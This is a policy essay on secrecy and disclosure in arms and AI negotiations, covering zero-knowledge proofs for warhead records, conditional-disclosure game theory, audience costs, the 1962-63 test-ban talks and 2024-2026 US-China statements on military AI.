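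Each entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules, for instance that a rail journey took a permitted length of time. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay. The United States then decides whether to accept the explanation.

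At agreed intervals, each side may also ask the other to open parts of some entries. Suppose the Americans take a warhead out of service at the Pantex plant in Texas and then repair it. Russia asks for the operation and location in the repair entry, and for the link to the entry before it. Russia learns that a repair took place in Texas. Since the rules require an entry for every move, it also learns that the warhead was already there when the Americans took it out of service. Each answer can reveal more than the detail requested, so the states have to limit how many questions they may ask.

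In tests on a rented cloud server, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and about 23 milliseconds to check. If the two countries made 10,000 entries a day, they would need about 260 such servers to prepare the proofs, a small number for a nuclear power. Thirty years of records would take up roughly 22 gigabytes.

The cryptography proves that the records are consistent, but not that they are true. If Russia never entered a warhead in its database, no proof would reveal the omission. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries already keep accurate databases for their own safety, and that running a false one alongside would risk losing track of real weapons or being caught by satellites. This is a good argument against large-scale fraud but a weaker one against leaving out a few warheads. Perry and Zhukov expect inspections to continue.

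A similar ledger could cover AI training. A developer would seal the record of each training run and prove that no run exceeded an agreed size. The ledger would have the same gap, because a developer could omit a run on undeclared chips. The records would also be less reliable to begin with. Private companies hold most of them, and no safety concern as strong as the risk of losing a warhead pushes those companies to keep complete records.

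### Proving that one has an exploit

Zero-knowledge proofs could also stop states from submitting guesses to a system like ExTRUST. *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains the method. The prover turns the target program and the processor it runs on into an enormous logical formula that is true only if some input lets an attacker take control. The prover then shows that it knows such an input without revealing it.

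The formulas can be impractically large. For a program with 50 megabytes of memory and an exploit of only 100 instructions, a simple formula would be at least 5 gigabytes. Checking the memory separately from the processor's other steps makes the formula much smaller. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) used zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate well-known flaws in older versions of real software, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. This shows that the method works beyond toy examples, but not yet that a state could use it for, say, the software in a substation.

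In 2026 Google tried something similar. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things. They published a zero-knowledge proof that their design for the attack existed, but kept the design secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that others could then verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack.

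Within weeks, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof that appeared to improve on Google's. Google's proof certified that a simulator had tested a secret design and counted its operations. Trail of Bits found bugs in the simulator and used them to make it miscount. The forged proof passed Google's own check, and its design appeared to need none of an especially demanding operation that Google's design needed at least 2.1 million times. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claim still stands. But a state could use an undiscovered bug of this kind to fake a proof that it had an exploit, and a rival that suspected a bug might not believe a genuine proof.

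The secret didn't last either. About two months after Google published the proof, the French researcher André Schrottenloher released a design that needs similar resources. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) is an account of the episode by one of the Google researchers, who now thinks they should have published everything. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can help them find it. Anyone willing to use force to get the secret also learns from the proof who has it.

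Google's own earlier papers contained the main idea, as Gidney admits, so a better-kept secret might have lasted longer. But a state that proves it has an exploit may still be in a worse position than Google was, because the proof normally specifies the program and version. The rival can then have its best engineers and AI tools search exactly that code, and fix the flaw once they find it.

So proving possession of an exploit has drawbacks, and a government would need a good reason to do it. It could make the claim less specific by proving that it has an exploit for at least one of 200 programs, without saying which. That would give the rival far more code to search, but the threat would be vaguer and the proof larger. Even a specific proof shows only that the exploit works on a particular copy of the software, not that the government can get into the network where the rival runs it.

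### Disclosure with conditions attached

A state might accept the drawbacks of disclosing information if it knew how its rival would respond. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies parties that reveal private information only if the other side has already committed to an acceptable response.

In the main example, two countries dispute territory worth 100 points. Each would lose 10 points by fighting. Country 2 is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30% chance. Country 1 thinks the two are equally likely. A strong country 2 would expect 60 points from a war, and a weak one 20. Country 1 does best by offering 20 points, which gives it 50 on average, although a strong country 2 will refuse and fight.

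A strong country 2 could let inspectors see its army, and country 1 would then raise its offer to 60. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences, and country 2 would lose, say, 15 points from an attack there. That would leave it with 45, so it keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

Now suppose country 1 can bind itself in advance to offer 65 points if country 2 proves strong and 25 if it proves weak, and never to attack the weak point. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if it can see that this promise is binding. There is then no war, and country 2 gets 5 points more than before whether it is strong or weak. Country 1's average rises from 50 to 55.

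DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional disclosure, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others were trying to punish it. These outcomes include every efficient deal that meets this condition, even where the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule it out. The difference is that disclosures in this model can't be false, so nobody has to be persuaded to tell the truth. DiGiovanni and Clifton's result also depends on several other assumptions.

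| What the theorem assumes | How well it fits governments |
|---|---|
| The other side can verify whatever a party discloses | Fairly well for missiles, badly for priorities |
| Parties can bind themselves to act and disclose under set conditions | Badly, because no court can enforce the promise |
| Each party's commitment can depend on the other's actual commitment | Badly, because a rival can read a treaty but not the secret orders behind it |
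| The parties start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding | Doubtful, since their intelligence agencies often disagree |
| The parties can all see the same random signal | Well, since any public lottery would do |

If each promise depends on the other, both sides could also wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with computer programs that read and simulate each other. Each program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking first, which ends the chain of simulations but leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. For future AI negotiators, they suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed computer, where they could inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to release.

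The conditions would be unnecessary if country 2 could show its strength without revealing its weak point, a property Daley calls filterability. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) write that a strong country would then disclose its strength voluntarily, and a country that stayed silent would look weak. Governments may find filterability easier to achieve than binding promises. A zero-knowledge proof could show the strength alone if both sides trusted the underlying data, but it is hard to imagine what data would prove the strength of a whole army.

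### How long the secrets last

A rival can store every message these systems produce and try to break the encryption decades later. The news site anoni.net gave ordinary internet users the same warning in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its unreleased AI models had found on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One result is an attack that uses a quantum computer to solve some of these problems faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that using it against the current US standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography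 results*, agreed that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December the US standards agency responded that it remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026).

CIRG expects the attack to improve, although it may never become practical. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far less effort. It also recommended hybrid schemes that combine different kinds of mathematics, and systems that let engineers quickly replace one scheme with another. Those steps protect future messages, but not a transcript that a rival has already copied.

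A separate announcement matters more for old transcripts. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the new standards are unaffected. But the weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", so diplomatic messages that relied on the affected methods were never as safe as their senders thought.

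If the cryptography behind the warhead passport were broken years later, the loss of secrecy would matter more than the loss of proof. Nobody gains much by forging a 2026 entry in 2050, but reading one could still reveal how a country moves and maintains its weapons. Perry and Zhukov have each state hash its data with both an American and a Russian function, since neither country trusts the other's. A cheat would have to defeat both functions to alter a record unnoticed. Secrecy is less well protected, because the two hashes are sent together and anyone who learned to reverse either one could read the data.

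Stealing a single key might be enough to open thirty years of sealed records, without any advance in mathematics. Each country generates the passport's random numbers from one long-term key. A spy who stole it could calculate all the numbers, then hash every permitted location and operation until the codes matched.

Some forms of multi-party computation stay secret even against unlimited computing power, but they generally need most of the participants to be honest. Two rivals can't rely on that, and ExTRUST assumes a dishonest majority. The rivals' secrets are therefore protected only while certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. How much this matters depends on what they submitted. Software makers will eventually fix most of the flaws submitted to ExTRUST, but a government's ranking of its interests may still be useful to a rival in later negotiations.

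## How does telling the other party differ from telling the public?

Suppose a government would stop asking to inspect its rival's AI data centres if the rival promised not to interfere with the government's power grid. Its delegates could tell the rival this in a private meeting, or its president could announce it on television.

| | Telling the other delegation | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|
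| Who can exploit the information? | The rival, and anyone who spies on it | Everyone, including criminals and third countries |
| Who can punish a reversal? | The rival, by distrusting later statements | Voters, legislators and allies as well |
| Can a negotiator float a concession and withdraw it? | Often, though the rival will remember it | Seldom without political damage |
| Who can hold the negotiator to account? | Superiors, and any legislators they brief | The whole legislature, the press and voters |

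Meeting in private does little to protect a government's security. It keeps the information from ransomware gangs, but the government probably fears the rival's hackers most, and the rival hears everything said in the meeting. The advantages of a private meeting are mainly political. Delegates can explore a trade that would anger voters, or even admit to hacking that their government denies in public. Afterwards, each government can choose what to include in its readout, its published summary of the meeting, as Washington and Beijing did in 2026.

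### Why a public position may be easier to believe

An audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public position. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who don't want to fight therefore have reason to back down early, so a leader's staying in gives a rival some evidence that the leader is willing to fight.

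In Fearon's model, what both sides already knew about the military balance has no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis begins. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

An invented example shows how this might work in arms talks. A government vows to sign nothing without a ban on attacks against power grids. Leaving without a deal is worth 20 points to it. If it cares a lot about its grid, a deal without the ban is worth only 10, so it will walk out if the rival refuses the ban. If it cares little, a deal without the ban is worth 30 and a deal with it is worth 40.

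In private, a government that cares little can make the vow and then drop it, losing only some of the rival's trust. Suppose it loses 5 points for dropping a public vow. A failed bluff then leaves it with 25 points instead of 30, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival gives in is more than one in three.

If the government would lose 15 points by dropping the vow, it would be left with 15, so it would do better to walk out with 20. The rival can now believe the vow, but it still doesn't know how much the government cares about its grid, because the government may be keeping the vow only to avoid that loss. A public position can therefore be good evidence of what a state will do while revealing little about its priorities.

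Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, reviews the evidence that audience costs exist. Michael Tomz found them in survey experiments. Trager and Lynn Vavreck found that they were large even compared with the electoral cost of losing a small conflict, and that they grew as threats became more specific. Kenneth Schultz argued that opposition parties make a government's threats more credible because they will expose a bluff. Jessica Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs too, which makes the advantage of democracies less clear.

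Other scholars doubt that audience costs have much influence on real crises. If they did, a leader who meant a threat should make it as explicit as possible, yet leaders often hedge. Voters may also care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech. The historical record is hard to interpret because leaders who expect voters to punish them for backing down will avoid it, leaving few punishments for historians to find. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing disputes about how much backing down harms leaders and how researchers could find out.

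Even if audience costs are real, public statements may not be much more convincing than private ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how willing a country was to fight. According to a 2023 draft, both kinds of threat made the country seem more determined, but public threats had only a slightly larger effect. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2019) used machine learning to study more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963. They found that officials often considered private statements more credible. They argue that officials struggle to pick out real signals among many public statements, and that private messages are more precise and direct.

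The Berlin documents are probably the better guide to how diplomats think, though they cover only one crisis. Nearly all of this research is about threats of force, so it is weaker evidence about a delegate who says that power grids matter more than autonomous weapons.

### Posturing in front of an audience

Voters often can't tell whether a negotiator shares their aims. In *Open-door or closed-door*, Stasavage (2004) argues that this gives negotiators a reason to take a harder line than the talks require when voters can watch them.

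Suppose a delegate can propose a compromise that the rival will certainly accept and that is worth 60 points to the delegate's country. A tougher demand would be worth 100, but the rival would accept it only 40% of the time, so on average it is worth 40. In a closed meeting, voters see the final deal but not who conceded first, so the delegate proposes the compromise. If voters are watching and would take this as a sign of weakness, the delegate might lose the equivalent of 25 points in reputation. The compromise is then worth only 35 to the delegate, who makes the tougher demand instead, and the talks fail 60% of the time.

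Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether to open parliaments to the public, and in more recent ones over meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers.

Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, reach a similar result when voters are unsure of a negotiator's skill rather than loyalty. Skill in their model means judging correctly what the opponent wants. When voters can watch the bargaining, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled. In arms talks, such a delegate might insist on a ban that the other side would never accept.

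An audience can also help the negotiator it is watching. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* models talks that a negotiator's constituents can break off after seeing the other side reject an offer. This makes the other side less likely to reject offers, so the negotiator can ask for more.

When a meeting is opened to the public, the real bargaining may take place elsewhere. Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, studied the EU Council from 1990 to 2019, as it became more open. Ministers increasingly used unminuted breaks, especially lunch, and often discussed controversial subjects during them. The use of breaks only correlated with the transparency reforms and the strength of Eurosceptic feeling at home, but this pattern fits the theory well.

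Summits have a similar problem. Min warned that talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un might be unwise. When leaders meet before lower-level officials have worked through the issues, Min argued, their talks are less likely to be truly private and more likely to produce posturing.

### Private threats and saving face

Audience costs affect the state receiving a threat as well as the one making it. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) modelled a crisis in which both leaders have domestic audiences and found that a private threat can work as well as a fully credible public one.

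Suppose a government tells its rival to remove its hackers from the national grid or face retaliation. The rival would lose 10 points by removing them and 40 if the government retaliated. If the threat is private, the rival may see only a 40% chance that the government will carry it out. Refusing would then lose the rival 16 points on average, more than the 10 it would lose by complying, so it gives in.

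A public threat might raise that chance to 80%, so the rival would lose 32 points by refusing. But its leader would now have to back down in front of voters or generals. If the humiliation takes away another 25 points, the rival would lose 35 in total by giving in, so it refuses. The public threat would have to be almost 90% credible to make the rival give in, while the private one succeeded at 40%.

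Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. Theodore Roosevelt privately let Britain know he was prepared to use force, and in 1903 the British member of a joint tribunal sided largely with the United States. The two Canadian members refused to sign the award.

The method requires a concession that outsiders won't notice. Hackers can leave a network quietly, but a government that scraps a large drone programme will have to explain why.

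Private threats can also put a state's credibility at risk. In a model by Anne Sartori, which Trager's review describes, a state caught bluffing loses credibility for a while. It therefore has reason to be honest about lesser issues, so that others will believe it about the most important ones. But a state with a good reputation will also fight over more issues to protect that reputation, and under a wide range of assumptions this makes war more likely overall.

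### When private reassurance leaks

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a Toulouse working paper by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), examines private reassurance rather than threats, and what happens when that reassurance becomes public. In the paper's model, two groups meet repeatedly. Each is permanently either "normal", preferring peace if it expects peace in return, or "bad", always fighting.

In each round an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The younger one remembers only whether the older one seemed to fight, and is sometimes wrong. Before they act, the older one can pay to send a private message of reassurance, and members of bad groups can send it too.

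Suppose each side gets 1 point from mutual peace and 0 from mutual conflict. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets half a point, and the victim loses 1 point. A normal player will choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Without messages, a normal older player who remembers an attack always fights.

Suppose this player can send a message for 0.3 points and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other group is bad. The paper's formula implies that a normal recipient will respond peacefully 75% of the time. If alarmed players send the message 60% of the time, the chance of conflict between two normal groups in this situation falls from 100% to 55%.

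Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that private messages make conflicts start less often but do not affect how long they last. In their model, a conflict ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for peace, so if the chance of this is 10% in each round, conflicts last ten rounds on average.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a small chance that the message and its result leak. A leaked success can produce a "peace trap", in which normal groups stay at peace forever, because bad groups never choose peace and one public success therefore proves that both groups are normal. A leaked failure can produce a "conflict trap", in which everyone fights because everyone expects to. They therefore favour public pledges where institutions can rally people around a first success, and back channels elsewhere.

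The paper also argues that leaked failures can make conflicts last longer, but its results about duration are shaky. The proofs rely on a case in which messages are easy to send and the sender attacks anyway. In the paper, some recipients respond peacefully in this case, but anyone who understood the situation would fight. Without this case, private messages might shorten conflicts too, because each round brings another chance to send one. It is still plausible that a public failure makes later offers harder to believe, but the paper doesn't establish how much harm this does.

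### Three inspections or seven

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In August 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union had proposed three inspections a year and the United States 20. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its proposal in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

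In August 1962 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and two colleagues talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in Dean's hotel room. They explained that the checks had to satisfy Congress and the American public as well as officials. They reported feeling sure there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction", according to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*.

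Dean had instructions not to discuss the number of inspections until Moscow accepted them in principle, as he later explained in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. But on 7 November he told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept "something like eight to ten", according to the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*.

On 19 December Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean remembered mentioning only eight to ten. That was already a large reduction from the 12 to 20 the Americans had wanted, and Kennedy had hoped Khrushchev would move up similarly from two or three.

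According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, no interpreter had been present, though Dean's aide confirmed Dean's figures. Dean also said that only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in areas without regular earthquakes. Kuznetsov may have heard "two" and misunderstood. Khrushchev may also have exaggerated the hint to get the Americans to accept fewer inspections, and the American documents can't rule that out. An unsigned note stating the number would have made both misunderstanding and exaggeration harder, but Dean would also have found it harder to disown.

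Kennedy's letter became public on 20 January 1963, during a series of private talks in New York and Washington. The American disarmament director, William Foster, said two days later that the publication might have changed the nature of the talks. Both sides still wanted privacy, but the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin said his government reserved the right to act freely if there were leaks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*.

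The private meetings produced some useful disclosures. The Soviets handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and the Americans supplied proposed sites for automatic ones. But on 31 January the Soviets ended the talks and returned to the larger disarmament committee in Geneva. The State Department's *258. Editorial Note* records that American officials thought Moscow wanted other countries there to put pressure on Washington. A government can use publicity to make its rival's position harder to maintain as well as to make its own more credible.

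The United States then reduced its demand to seven inspections. In March the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, defended that figure in public before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Rusk said that fewer inspections would be enough because scientists had cut their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. The offer depended on further agreement about how to choose sites, team size and the area teams could search. Rusk also promised that any ban would go to the Senate as a treaty.

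Soviet diplomats could also read this testimony. The claim made in Dean's hotel room that Congress had to be satisfied could have been a bargaining tactic, but a public hearing let them see the senators' concerns directly. The hearing also made the American position less flexible, because Rusk had justified seven inspections by the number of earthquakes and would have needed a new reason to accept five.

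Foster told the Evening Star that getting a treaty through the Senate "would be tough" but possible (*Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*, 1963). Others predicted the worst fight since the one over joining the League of Nations.

On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a treaty that did not cover underground tests, and initialled it ten days later. To settle the last differences over its text, the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in exchange for the Soviets accepting one that allowed countries to withdraw. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

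Publicity may have kept the two governments from compromising on five inspections, since both had defended their numbers in public by then and would have had to explain a change. But they had also failed to agree on how inspections would work, and Khrushchev had said in January that he thought inspections unnecessary and was offering them only for the sake of an agreement. There is stronger evidence that careless private hints can cause trouble, since Dean's conversation left the two governments arguing for months over what he had said.

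### Objections to secret talks

Voters cannot judge a negotiator whose offers they never see. One remedy is to brief legislators in private. In 1963 the Senate committee held closed sessions as well as public hearings, and Foster also testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. But each person briefed increases the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 18% for a committee of 20 and 63% for all 100 senators. Voters also have to trust the legislators, who can't repeat what they have heard.

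Private talks may harm allies who are excluded from them. Britain asked to join the private talks of January 1963, but the Soviets formally accepted its participation only after the fourth meeting. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private settlements of World Trade Organization disputes let states make deals at others' expense. Two powers could do the same in a cyber agreement by promising to spare each other's power grids while leaving their hackers free to attack everyone else's. Consulting allies early reduces this risk, though they may leak details or object to a useful deal.

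Secrecy can also backfire when a deal needs approval. At an event reported by Tufts University, Troitskiy said that early privacy can widen the range of possible agreements, but prolonged secrecy may leave the public feeling ambushed and endanger ratification. The Kennedy administration sounded out key senators during the final talks in Moscow, then took several to the signing. This helped build support, but the senators at the signing had no chance to change the terms.

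Troitskiy also warned of strategic leaks, which may be true or false. Governments could guard against false leaks by agreeing on minutes after each meeting and exchanging a hash of them, as with the sealed records in the warhead passport. Either side could later publish the minutes and prove they were genuine. But delegates would then be less willing to suggest ideas they might need to disown.

Publishing the record after a delay protects the talks while they last. The State Department published its volume on the test-ban negotiations in 1995, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were long dead, so it was more useful to historians than to voters. After a shorter delay, officials might still be in office to answer for what they had said, but they would also have more reason to bargain in informal meetings without minutes.

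## What have the United States and China said to each other, and in public, about military AI?

The United States and China have not published minutes of their talks on AI, so outsiders have to rely on readouts, speeches, interviews and votes. In 2026, these often gave different impressions of what the two governments had agreed.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Both governments said very little publicly about what they would accept. China's complaint was probably sincere, since Xi Jinping was still asking for looser controls on advanced chips more than two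 years later.

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement. Neither leader had much to gain by letting software launch a nuclear war, so the statement was easy to believe but revealed little about either side's priorities. It covers only the final decision, and a president who orders a launch may still be relying on AI that has reported an incoming attack or recommended targets.

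### The Beijing summit of May 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the visit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with benefits for "businesses and consumers around the world".

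Beijing was the first to formally announce talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. At that point Trump and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it only informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing may have been keener to be seen talking about AI, or Washington may just have been slower to publish.

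Outside experts have been more specific about what China wants. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that Anthropic's limited release of a powerful model, Mythos, had changed the discussion. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they worried that American companies would build strong hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

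If Lee is right, China's interest in a dialogue is partly a sign of weakness, which would explain why Chinese officials don't say so. But this is an analyst's inference, and China could also want talks because it hopes to slow American companies down or fears losing control of its own models.

### Two versions of the September agreement

On 20 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese side disclosed much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained one sentence on AI, which said only that the two teams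 had discussed it.

Four days later a commerce ministry spokesman called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.

The setting affects what the two sides can tell each other. Economic officials can easily link AI safety to tariffs or chips, which gives them more to bargain with. They probably know less about military systems than defence officials do, which, as with the Soviet diplomats in the SALT talks, protects secrets but makes it harder for them to explain what their armed forces most need.

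Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. In its first readout, the Chinese government said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control". On the evening of 25 September, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which described a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Someone who read only these two documents might think that Washington had announced an agreement that Beijing described only as an aspiration.

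The gap nearly disappeared the next day, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' sentences on AI, which match closely.

| | Washington, 25 September | Beijing, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
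| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

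Beijing's list leaves out human control, which had been prominent in its first readout. This suggests that human control was Xi's own position, while the two sides had agreed to the dialogue and the channel.

The difference in names could affect which incidents the two governments report to each other. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI". If "super intelligence" is just another name for AI, the channel covers any AI failure, including a targeting program that mistakes a bus for a tank. If it means only the most advanced models, the channel may not cover that program. Each government could honestly believe that it had no duty to report an incident that the other expected to hear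 about.

The Chinese list also says, separately from the eight outcomes, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not connect the memorandum with AI.

### Trump's guardrail and Bessent's proposal

While Bessent was offering China a notification system, Trump was publicly opposing new rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

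The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A duty to warn the other side about accidents doesn't restrict what either side builds or uses, so Trump could support it and still oppose guardrails. If audience costs are real, his public statements make it harder for him to accept limits on American models later, but not to agree to a hotline. Alternatively, Trump and Bessent may have disagreed. Chinese officials had to decide which of them to believe, and may have had no better evidence than journalists did.

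Trump was also announcing Xi's preference. Standing beside him a few hours later, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi's statement neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim, because a government can favour human control and still want no binding limits.

Xi was also addressing other governments. Roytburg notes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before, and that Beijing was building its own coalition. In July it had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Because Xi's phrase appeals to so many governments, it is weak evidence of what China would insist on in private.

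### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out, so it is unclear whether China had agreed to discuss them or only the United States wanted to.

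Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
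- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These three versions would have quite different effects. Suppose a drone loses its radio link, finds a lorry and attacks it. The first version seems to forbid this, but the other two probably allow it, because destroying one lorry is not a major operation. If a general approves a week-long air campaign and software then chooses every target, that satisfies the third version but arguably breaks the first. "Involved" could also mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person could call it off.

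The official Chinese account supports part of what Bessent said. 杨 and 王 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times. They did not mention military decisions. They also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". They used his term in reporting his remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI in reporting Xi's.

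Bessent may still have been right, since readouts leave things out and a general commitment to human control could include military uses. But both governments published the nuclear statement of 2024, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen did announce something less concrete, a plan of action for "constructive strategic stability". Xi may have agreed with a general remark by Trump that Bessent then made more specific. Without an agreed text, the two governments could later argue over what their leaders said, as Washington and Moscow did over Arthur Dean's hint about inspections.

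It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had announced a date for it. Neither the Chinese readout nor the published account of Bessent's interview mentions such a meeting or any decision on how the incident channel would work. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but they discussed safety at sea and in the air, according to the Chinese defence ministry's summary in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The summary does not mention AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

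### Confidence-building or arms control?

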